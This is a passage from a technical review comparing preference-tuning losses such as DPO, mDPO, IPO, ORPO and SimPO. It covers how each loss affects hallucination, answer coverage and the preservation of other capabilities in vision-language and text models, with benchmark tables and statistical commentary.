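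The comparison covers only reasoning with images, so it does not show whether MPO preserved other abilities. Zhu and colleagues report text-only scores for just the finished models. InternVL3-8B averages 72.9 over 17 text tests, against 69.4 for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which started from the same pre-trained language model. But InternVL3-8B scores lower on the programming tests HumanEval (78.1 against 82.3) and MBPP (69.3 against 74.3). Its pre-training included about 25% text-only data, so these differences cannot be attributed to MPO.

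### The anchor and the image pairs in mDPO

*mDPO* adds one term against likelihood displacement and another against ignoring the image. The first, called an anchor, applies only to the chosen answer:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta_w - \delta)$$

The anchor has the same form as the first half of MPO's quality term, but δ stays fixed at zero, so the threshold does not fall when the rewards do. In the invented example, the anchor rises from 0.69 to 1.31 as the chosen answer becomes less likely. This almost cancels the fall in the DPO loss, and the sum of the two drops only from 1.39 to 1.37. If the model had reached the same gap of 28 without lowering the chosen answer's probability, the sum would have dropped to 0.75. Displacement is still possible, but it barely lowers the combined loss.

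The motivation for the other term was an experiment in which the researchers removed every image from the preference data. They trained Bunny-3B on 10,000 pairs, once with the images and once without, and its MMHal-Bench score was about the same. DPO could evidently get most of its effect on this benchmark from the text alone. The added pairs therefore keep the question and the chosen answer the same and change only the image:

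$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\Delta_w(v) - \Delta_w(v')\right]\right)$$

Here Δ_w(v) is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability from the reference model when the prompt includes the original image v. Δ_w(v′) is the same change with a worse image v′, by default a random crop that apparently keeps less than 20% of the picture. The loss falls when the model, relative to the reference model, raises the probability of the answer more with v than with v′. A model cannot lower the loss by learning which wording people prefer, because the answer is the same for both images.

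The researchers tested each term on Bunny-3B. The last column gives the share of responses that mention at least one absent object:

| Loss | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, hallucinating responses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO + image pairs | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| DPO + both | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image pairs did more than the anchor, which on its own added only 0.08 points on MMHal-Bench. That is within the noise, because the benchmark has only 96 questions and the standard error of a difference between two models is roughly 0.3 points if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2. The anchor looks more useful alongside the image pairs, where it added 0.46 points and lowered the rate of hallucinating responses by another 7.3 percentage points. These scores measure hallucination rather than the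 chosen answer's probability, so they do not show directly that the anchor stopped displacement.

Further anchors did not help. Also holding down the probability of the rejected answer left the MMHal-Bench score almost unchanged at 2.98, and adding a third anchor for the cropped image lowered it to 2.85. The share of hallucinating responses on Object HalBench rose with each extra anchor, from 27.0% to 29.3% and then to 34.7%.

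The choice of worse image mattered more. When the worse image was a random image instead of a crop, 40.7% of responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination. The researchers suggest that a random image is too easy to tell from the original, which resembles the problem of easy pairs in ordinary DPO.

About half of the improvement over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of its eight question types, in which the questions contain false premises about the image. Bunny's score on these questions was 0.83 before tuning, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 with both added terms. A model that uses the image should improve most on this type. Bunny's score on questions about attributes such as colour fell from 3.92 to 3.08, but there are 12 questions of each type, so this fall may be due to chance.

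The added terms also account for most of Bunny's drop in coverage on AMBER. DPO alone lowered coverage by 1.5 points, and the full mDPO loss lowered it by 8.2. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO raised coverage by 3.3 points, and the added terms removed most of that gain. *mDPO* describes the drop in coverage as minor compared with the reduction in hallucination. It reports no general benchmarks and lists its narrow range of tests as a limitation, so its results do not show that the terms preserve other capabilities.

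### Weighting tokens and segments

A developer can also change how much each part of an answer counts. Ordinary DPO adds the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight. A weighted version replaces the sum with

$$\sum_t w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t, y_{<t} is the text before it and w_t is its weight. If the chosen answer corrects "vase" to "cup", the developer can give that word a higher weight than the rest of the sentence. Yu and colleagues did this with the human corrections in RLHF-V. The aim is to concentrate training on the error, so that it changes the model's general style and answer length less.

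Pairs with identical openings have a similar effect without explicit weights. When Wang and colleagues built pairs without a known solution, they gave both answers the same first half. The log-probabilities of that half cancel in the DPO loss, so only the second half affects the comparison. On Object HalBench, 7.6% of responses contained a hallucination when the answers shared their first half, compared with 9.3% when they shared a quarter and 11.6% when they shared three quarters. The test has 300 responses, so the differences from the half-shared setting amount to 5 and 12 responses. They also concern hallucination rather than lost capabilities.

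Weights can also correct for answer length. In the original MPO, the SFT term averages over tokens, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. Zhu and colleagues instead give each token in an answer of length l a weight of 1/√l. A 400-token answer then counts twice as much as a 100-token one, whereas summing over tokens would make it count four times as much. They chose this weighting as a compromise between favouring long and short answers, but their comparison with and without MPO does not isolate the weighting's effect.

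Earlier experiments had mixed results. Cutting answers to 90 tokens, which amounts to giving every later token a weight of zero, improved accuracy on questions about charts, but averaging log-probabilities per token made LLaVA much worse in Li and colleagues' search over training settings. Neither experiment tested whether extra weight on the corrected words preserves abilities that ordinary DPO would reduce.

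### A stronger pull towards the reference model

The simplest way to restrain preference tuning is to raise β. With β = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the model in the example would reach the same loss at a gap of 5.6 instead of 28. If the drop in the chosen answer's log-probability made up the same share of the gap, it would be 2 instead of 10. A larger β can therefore limit likelihood displacement, but it does not rule it out.

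Wang and colleagues conclude that the reference model is important and should stay frozen, because methods that updated or removed it did worse in their comparison of loss functions. That result supports using a fixed reference, but it does not show that a stronger pull towards it would be better, because their main experiments kept β, which sets the strength of that pull, at 0.1.

In experiments that varied β, it protected capabilities only partially. With CHAIR-DPO, a larger β kept slightly more coverage but left more hallucinations. Qiu and colleagues saw no steady improvement on GQA, and their method of raising β on easy pairs helped mainly on SEED-Bench.

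### PEA-DPO's general-capability results

*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes the reference model and still reports that its method preserves or slightly improves general capabilities. Like mDPO, the method adds pairs that differ only in the image. To make the worse image, it makes 30 copies of the original, masks a random 9% of each and keeps the copy that CLIP rates as least similar to the original, because that mask should cover something important.

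The loss uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token, and ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\big(1.5 - [\ell(y_w \mid x, v) - \ell(y_l \mid x, v)]\big) + 0.2\,\text{ReLU}\big(4.5 - [\ell(y_w \mid x, v) - \ell(y_w \mid x, v')]\big)$$

Each part of the loss stops contributing once its gap reaches the target, 1.5 for the two answers and 4.5 for the two images. This could prevent a model from widening the gap on easy pairs indefinitely. However, a gap of 4.5 means that a typical token of the chosen answer is 90 times more likely with the full image than with 9% of it masked. Few pairs seem likely to reach that target, so the image term may stay active throughout training. The loss also lacks an anchor, so both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further, as in DPO.

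Feng and colleagues used PEA-DPO to train LLaVA-1.5 on 22,000 preference pairs from RLAIF-V. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%. They compared how many real objects their model and two other tuned models mentioned on Object HalBench, to show that the improvement did not come just from saying less. Their model's recall was 52.3%, close to the 54.5% of the better of the other two. But they give no recall for the untuned LLaVA, so the comparison does not show how much detail tuning removed.

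Their claim about general capabilities rests on four benchmarks, one of which has two sets of questions. AI2D asks about science diagrams. The last column compares each change with its standard error, treating the two models' results as independent samples:

| Benchmark | Questions (approx.) | Before | After | Change | Size in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 30.3 | 32.8 | +2.5 | 1.5 |
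| AI2D | 3,100 | 49.1 | 51.9 | +2.8 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 82.3 | 86.5 | +4.2 | – |
| MMMU, validation | 900 | 32.1 | 30.8 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| MMMU, test | 10,500 | 35.3 | 33.4 | −1.9 | 2.9 |

Feng and colleagues describe performance on MMMU as comparable, which is fair for the validation set, where the drop is about 12 questions. On the much larger test set, the drop is about 200 questions, so it is better supported than the gains on MMStar and AI2D. The gain on LLaVA-Bench comes from only 60 answers, graded by GPT-4o.

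These benchmarks are also a mild test of preservation, because the untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B has little accuracy to lose on them. Most questions in MMMU and MMStar have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the model scores only 5 to 10 points above that. Drops in accuracy would be easier to detect with a stronger starting model, or on GQA and SEED-Bench, where other LLaVA models lost the most after DPO.

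## Loss functions compared on the same model and data

DPO is one of many losses that train a model on preference pairs. Some alternatives stop widening the gap between the two answers once it reaches a fixed size, some update or drop the reference model, and some divide log-probabilities by answer length. Each change should prevent some side effects and may cause others. Testing this requires training the same model on the same data with each loss, as Amirloo and colleagues did with three losses on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Wang and colleagues did with ten on InternVL2-8B. In both studies, the differences between losses are smaller and less orderly than one would expect from the formulas.

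### Losses that stop at a target gap

Let z be the scaled gap β(Δ_w − Δ_l), where Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities from the reference model. The DPO loss, −log σ(z), keeps falling as z grows because most pairs have a single label, which is used as if the chosen answer would win every comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that would require an infinitely higher reward, so the loss has no minimum at any finite gap.

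Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with the squared distance from a target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = (z - 1)^2$$

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's tendency to overfit to such one-sided labels. Some versions put the target at a different multiple of 1/β, but it is always finite. SLiC and RSO use a hinge loss instead, which drops to zero once the gap is wide enough:

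$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\ 1 - z)$$

RSO, like DPO, measures the gap between the two answers relative to a reference model. The original SLiC compares the answers' log-probabilities directly and adds an SFT term.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider at different values of z. A negative number means the loss pushes the gap narrower.

| Loss | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
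| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| IPO | 2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | −8.00 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses in a pair reaches the target, hinge losses give no further gradient and IPO keeps the margin at the target, while DPO continues to widen it, though weakly. IPO and hinge losses should therefore leave the model closer to its starting point than DPO does, especially if the data contain many easy pairs.

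Neither loss rules out likelihood displacement, because both depend only on the gap. With β = 0.1, a model reaches the target if the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's by 20. A finite target can only limit the displacement.

### IPO and SLiC on LLaVA-1.6-7B

Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on POVID's 17,000 pairs with DPO, IPO and SLiC. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which they used DPO on 5,000 of the pairs.

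| Training | POPE | MMHal-Bench, image-checked | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| DPO | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| IPO | 87.62 | 3.11 | 82.34 | 43.99 | 69.81 |
| SLiC | 88.28 | 3.15 | 81.99 | 41.51 | 74.32 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |

DPO lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.3 points, while IPO preserved it and reduced hallucination in open answers about as much as DPO did. But IPO raised coverage by only 1.7 points, less than a third of DPO's gain. SLiC had similar effects to DPO on coverage and MM-Vet. On GQA and on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, the models tuned with each of the three losses scored within 0.3 points of the untuned model.

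The settings suggest that IPO may simply have moved the model less, rather than being a gentler loss. The team tried β values from 0.8 to 1.0 for IPO, but from 0.05 to 0.5 for DPO and from 0.02 to 0.2 for SLiC. In the formula above, IPO's β values put its target at a gap of only 1.0 to 1.25. At a gap of 1.25, DPO still pushes with 70% to 97% of its initial strength, depending on β. SLiC's hinge loss would stop at a gap between 5 and 50, which could explain why SLiC behaved like DPO even though its loss also has a stopping point.

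This calculation assumes that the gap uses total log-probabilities. Some implementations of IPO average them over tokens, and a target of about 1 per token would mean a much larger total change for a long answer. The paper gives a formula only for DPO, so its settings alone don't show whether its IPO loss used totals or averages.

The run on 5,000 pairs is more direct evidence. It used the ordinary DPO loss with less data, and its LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet scores were within 0.6 points of IPO's. It also gained more coverage. Less training with DPO therefore avoided most of the same drops in score.

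IPO's gain on MMHal-Bench was as large as DPO's. If IPO had only moved the model a shorter distance in the same direction, this gain should have shrunk along with its other effects. But the benchmark is too small to distinguish a full gain from half of one, so this result does not support a gentler loss. MM-Vet has a similar problem because each score has a standard error of about 3 points.

Plotting each score against the distance from the reference model, for several values of β per loss, would show whether one loss is gentler than another. A model trained with a gentler loss would lose less MM-Vet accuracy at the same distance.

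### Losses that change the reference or judge answers separately

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data because the model overfits to the given pairs. Conservative DPO (cDPO) allows for this by assuming that a share ε of the labels is wrong:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$$

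The second term grows as the gap widens, so this loss also has a finite target, which is z = 2.2 when ε = 0.1. RobustDPO makes the same assumption but subtracts the second term and rescales the result, to correct for wrong labels on average. Its push towards a wider gap therefore never falls to zero, and levels off at 0.125 when ε = 0.1, so RobustDPO should carry a greater risk of displacement than cDPO.

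TR-DPO updates the reference model during training to reduce overfitting, but this also removes a restraint. Suppose DPO has widened a gap to z = 2.5, reducing its push from 0.5 to 0.076. Copying the current weights into the reference model resets the push to 0.5, because both answers' probability changes are measured relative to that model and return to zero. The calculation then ignores any probability the chosen answer has already lost, so small losses can accumulate over many updates.

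Such drift affects long answers most. If it gives each token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, a 300-token answer fails 26% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a one-token answer.

ORPO has no reference model. It adds a comparison of odds to the SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

Here p_w and p_l are the geometric mean probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. If p_w is 0.5, p_l is 0.4 and λ is 0.1, pushing p_l down to 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.04. Raising p_w from 0.5 to 0.52 lowers the SFT part by the same amount. ORPO should therefore behave much like SFT. It protects the chosen answer's probability but does not hold the rest of the model near its starting point.

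Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), the quality term in MPO, scores each answer separately against a moving threshold, which should discourage displacement. SPPO goes further by pushing the chosen answer's reward towards a fixed target of ½ and the rejected answer's towards −½. AOT compares the reward distribution of all chosen answers with that of all rejected answers, instead of comparing pair by pair.

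### Ten losses on InternVL2-8B

Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B with each of these losses except SLiC on preference pairs from M3CoT, the benchmark of multi-step image questions. They tested each model on M3CoT twice, once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with one for step-by-step reasoning. For five of the losses, they repeated the training with an added SFT term. ORPO appears only in the last two columns because its loss already includes an SFT term.

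| Loss | Direct | Step by step | Direct, with SFT term | Step by step, with SFT term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 59.3 | 57.0 | – | – |
| SFT only | – | – | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| DPO | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| RSO | 74.2 | 74.3 | – | – |
| IPO | 72.8 | 73.1 | – | – |
| cDPO | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| RobustDPO | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
| BCO | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
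| SPPO | 66.2 | 67.4 | – | – |
| AOT | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| TR-DPO | 75.9 | 66.8 | – | – |
| ORPO | – | – | 66.6 | 73.9 |

The models trained with each loss all scored higher than the untuned model, as expected after training on the same kind of question. A model that has trouble with long answers should score lower when prompted to answer step by step, so a gap between the two prompts would suggest a side effect. The standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.3 points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

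The results partly fit the predictions. The four losses with a finite target (RSO, IPO, cDPO and SPPO) scored at least as well with the step-by-step prompt as with the direct prompt. DPO, RobustDPO and TR-DPO, which have no such target, scored lower with the step-by-step prompt. TR-DPO dropped the most, by 9.1 points, although its direct score was almost identical to DPO's. Among the losses without an SFT term, BCO scored highest under both prompts. ORPO scored close to SFT with the direct prompt but 5.4 points higher with the step-by-step prompt.

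IPO's direct score was 3.0 points below DPO's, while their step-by-step scores were nearly equal. On this model too, a bounded loss produced less of the intended change. SPPO hardly beat SFT. Part of the reason may be that the team used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all ten losses, which would make a loss that needs a different rate look worse than it is. In a separate test, a tenfold lower rate gave only moderate gains and a tenfold higher one caused a drastic drop.

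Another result makes the step-by-step column less reliable. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on a weighted mixture of DPO and cDPO. The cDPO loss is DPO plus a correction for wrong labels, so the mixture is mathematically the same as cDPO with a smaller ε. Its step-by-step score should have fallen between DPO's 72.7 and cDPO's 76.8, but it was 67.1, while its direct score of 76.6 was unremarkable. Without an SFT term, step-by-step scores may therefore vary by five points or more for reasons unrelated to the design of the loss. TR-DPO's 66.8 also comes from a single run of this kind, so its low score fits the theory but needs to be replicated.

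Adding the SFT term made the results much more uniform. With it, DPO, RobustDPO, BCO, AOT and the DPO–cDPO mixture all scored between 78.0 and 78.9 when the model answered step by step. It raised DPO's score by 6.2 points, RobustDPO's by 3.8 and AOT's by 2.0.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the SFT term helped all of the DPO variants they extended, but this is true only of the difference between the step-by-step and direct scores. BCO's step-by-step score stayed at 78.4 and cDPO's fell from 76.8 to 74.2. The difference improved for both because their direct scores fell more. Apart from DPO itself, the researchers extended only losses that had already beaten DPO on the step-by-step prompt, and they left out RSO and IPO, which had beaten it narrowly. It is therefore unknown whether an SFT term would help TR-DPO.

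The evidence for keeping the reference model frozen comes from TR-DPO and ORPO. ORPO differs from DPO in other ways besides lacking a reference model, and its designers meant it to replace the SFT stage rather than follow it. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), whose ablations use the newer Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, offers a possible counterexample. It split the preference data into three parts and trained on them in sequence, averaging 61.0 on an in-house benchmark, against 59.3 for single-stage DPO. Such iterative training usually takes each stage's result as the next stage's reference model. If that happened here, a few well-spaced updates did no harm, and TR-DPO's problem may be that it updates every few steps.

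M3CoT tests only the skill that the training data taught. Wang and colleagues compared only losses with an SFT term on broader tests. The ten-loss comparison therefore shows which losses damage long answers, but not how the losses rank in their effect on unrelated abilities.

### Losses that average over tokens

SimPO removes the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length. *SimPO* (2024) defines the loss as

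$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should lead. The averaging removes the incentive that DPO's token sums create. Suppose the chosen answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one 100, with average log-probabilities of −0.7 and −0.9. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the loss is 0.744. If every token's log-probability falls by 0.1, both averages fall equally and the loss is still 0.744, whereas the DPO loss would drop. A model can no longer lower its loss just by becoming readier to stop.

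The same example shows a weakness of SimPO, whose loss would also stay the same if every token's log-probability fell by 1, even though the chosen answer would then be e⁶⁰ times less likely. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss reflects such a fall.

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) keeps the reference model and averages the change in log-probability from it over the tokens in each answer. According to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025), LN-DPO produces more concise answers than DPO in text models, where DPO tends to favour long ones. With image data whose chosen answers are shorter than the rejected ones, the same correction should have the opposite effect and preserve detail.

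The available results on vision-language models do not support this. PEA-DPO, which resembles SimPO in both respects, lowered coverage, although its training data and extra image term could also be responsible. Averaging the log-probabilities in DPO was also harmful in Li and colleagues' search over settings.

Much of the damage, though, probably occurred because Li and colleagues left β at 0.1 when they switched to averages. With that β, the DPO gradient still has 95% of its initial weight when the difference reaches 1 per token. Averaging over tokens requires a much larger β, so the result is weak evidence about how length normalisation performs with suitable settings.

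### SimPO, KTO and ORPO on text-only models

KTO trains on individual answers labelled good or bad rather than on pairs, and weights the two kinds differently to imitate human loss aversion. Most comparisons that include KTO or SimPO use text-only models, so they test whether a loss function preserves general knowledge and reasoning, but not how it affects image descriptions.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven multiple-choice benchmarks before and after tuning. The table shows the change in points on five of them. DPOP adds a penalty to DPO when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

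| Loss | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +4.7 | −4.8 | −9.5 | +6.4 | −9.6 | −3.2 |
| SimPO | +1.7 | +4.8 | +0.2 | −5.5 | +6.6 | +1.1 |
| DPO + SFT | +5.6 | −4.6 | −0.6 | −1.7 | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| DPOP | +7.1 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

Only DPO lowered the average. Both ways of protecting the chosen answer prevented this drop, which agrees with the InternVL2 results. SimPO also avoided the drop, despite having neither a reference model nor an SFT term, but it lost 5.5 points on HellaSwag, where DPO gained 6.4.

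Large gains and losses partly cancel out in the averages, and some of them may reflect changes in answer format. The untuned model scored only 43.3 on MMLU, far below its usual score in the high 60s, so a tuned model could have gained points just by answering in a more suitable format.

Judged conversation tests separate the losses less clearly. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports MT-Bench scores for ten losses, averaged over four text models. All ten lie between 8.78 and 9.18, compared with 8.13 before preference tuning. DPO averages 9.05, SimPO 8.98, ORPO 8.93, IPO 8.88 and KTO 8.78. The ranking of losses also depends on the test. *SimPO* lists length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval of 44.7% for a Llama 3 model tuned with SimPO, 35.6% with IPO and 28.5% with ORPO, but the same three models score 8.0, 8.3 and 8.0 on MT-Bench.

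ORPO's results vary the most. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tuned three small models and graded them from 1 to 10 in the eight subject categories that MT-Bench uses:

| Model | Untuned | DPO | KTO | SimPO | ORPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | – | 7.39 | 7.28 | 7.33 | 5.41 |

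ORPO severely degraded the Llama model in every category and clearly weakened the Qwen model, but it was no worse than DPO on SmolLM. The lack of a reference model cannot be the whole cause, since SimPO has none either and gave the best result on Llama. ORPO's reliance on SFT, which trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, may matter more. If those answers are worse than the model's own, imitating them harms the model, and ORPO has no reference model to limit the harm.

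Yuan cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. *SimPO* also found that many variants had no advantage over DPO, but that the SimPO method did.

### A protected answer and a lost skill

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) tested length-normalised DPO with an SFT term in more detail than any of these comparisons, but only on text. Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 549 synthetic preference pairs about company filings. In most pairs, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words and the rejected one a shorter version without the figures and dates. The rest contrasted correct and incorrect choices of a software tool.

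Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on three tasks with 160 questions each. In the extraction task, the model must give a company's ticker and the section and date of a filing. In the tool task, it must produce a structured command. In the routing task, it must answer with one of five fixed labels and nothing else.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval across seeds |
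| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 |
| Tool command | 98.8 | 95.2 | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 |
| Routing | 93.8 | 63.6 | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 |

The SFT term seems to have prevented likelihood displacement on the training pairs. The chosen answers' average log-probability stayed close to its starting value, and at least 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Yet routing accuracy fell by 30 points, so preventing displacement on the training pairs does not guarantee that a model keeps its other skills. Yuan did not train a model without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage. Yuan also did not compare the results with ordinary DPO.

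Routing resembles a short-answer benchmark, so its errors help distinguish wrong answers from wrong formatting. At the end of training, 10.6% of routing outputs did not start with a valid label, and another 25.8% gave a valid but incorrect one. The total error rate before tuning was 6.3%, so at least 19 of the 30 percentage points lost were wrong answers in the right format. The invalid outputs were mostly invented labels in the style of the real ones, such as a string of capitals about quarterly revenue, rather than full sentences. Training on long answers can therefore cause real errors on short ones, at least in this small model.

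In extraction, the apparent drop in accuracy midway through training was a scoring artifact. A strict scorer gave the models an average accuracy of 61.6%, but accuracy was 98.8% once "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same section. The same loss function and data caused a real drop on another task, and only inspecting the outputs distinguished the two cases.

Yuan suggests that routing performance fell most because its terse format is furthest from the long chosen answers. This is a guess based on three tasks, and extraction's format is also far from those answers. The extraction questions shared companies and filing sections with the training data, which may have limited the decline on that task. Yuan adapted only 8 of the model's 32 layers, and the chosen and rejected answers were easy to tell apart, so other models and data could give a different pattern.

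The table summarises the evidence on each loss. Unless it mentions text models, the results come from LLaVA-1.6-7B or InternVL2-8B.

| Loss | What improved | What fell | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | Coverage and POPE; both kinds of answer on M3CoT | MM-Vet; average of seven tests on a text model | Moderate, though the MM-Vet loss is within noise |
| IPO | POPE, with little change in MM-Vet | Nothing clear, but smaller gains in coverage and direct answers than DPO | Weak; it may only have moved the model less |
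| SLiC and RSO | Coverage and POPE (SLiC); both kinds of answer on M3CoT (RSO) | MM-Vet (SLiC), within noise | Weak; one run of each |
| BCO | Both kinds of answer on M3CoT, without an SFT term | Nothing on M3CoT | Moderate for M3CoT; untested elsewhere without an SFT term |
| TR-DPO | Direct answers, as much as with DPO | Step-by-step answers, 5.9 points below DPO | Weak; one run, and a near-equivalent of cDPO fell as far |
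| ORPO | Step-by-step answers, more than with SFT | Conversation scores of two text models out of three | Moderate that results are unreliable |
| SimPO | Average of seven tests on a text model | HellaSwag on the same model | Text models only |
| DPO with an SFT term | Step-by-step answers, 6.2 points above DPO | Nothing clear on M3CoT | The best supported, with similar gains for two other losses |
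| Length-normalised DPO with an SFT term | Nothing; extraction stayed level | Routing, by 30 points | Strong for one 4-billion-parameter text model; eight seeds |
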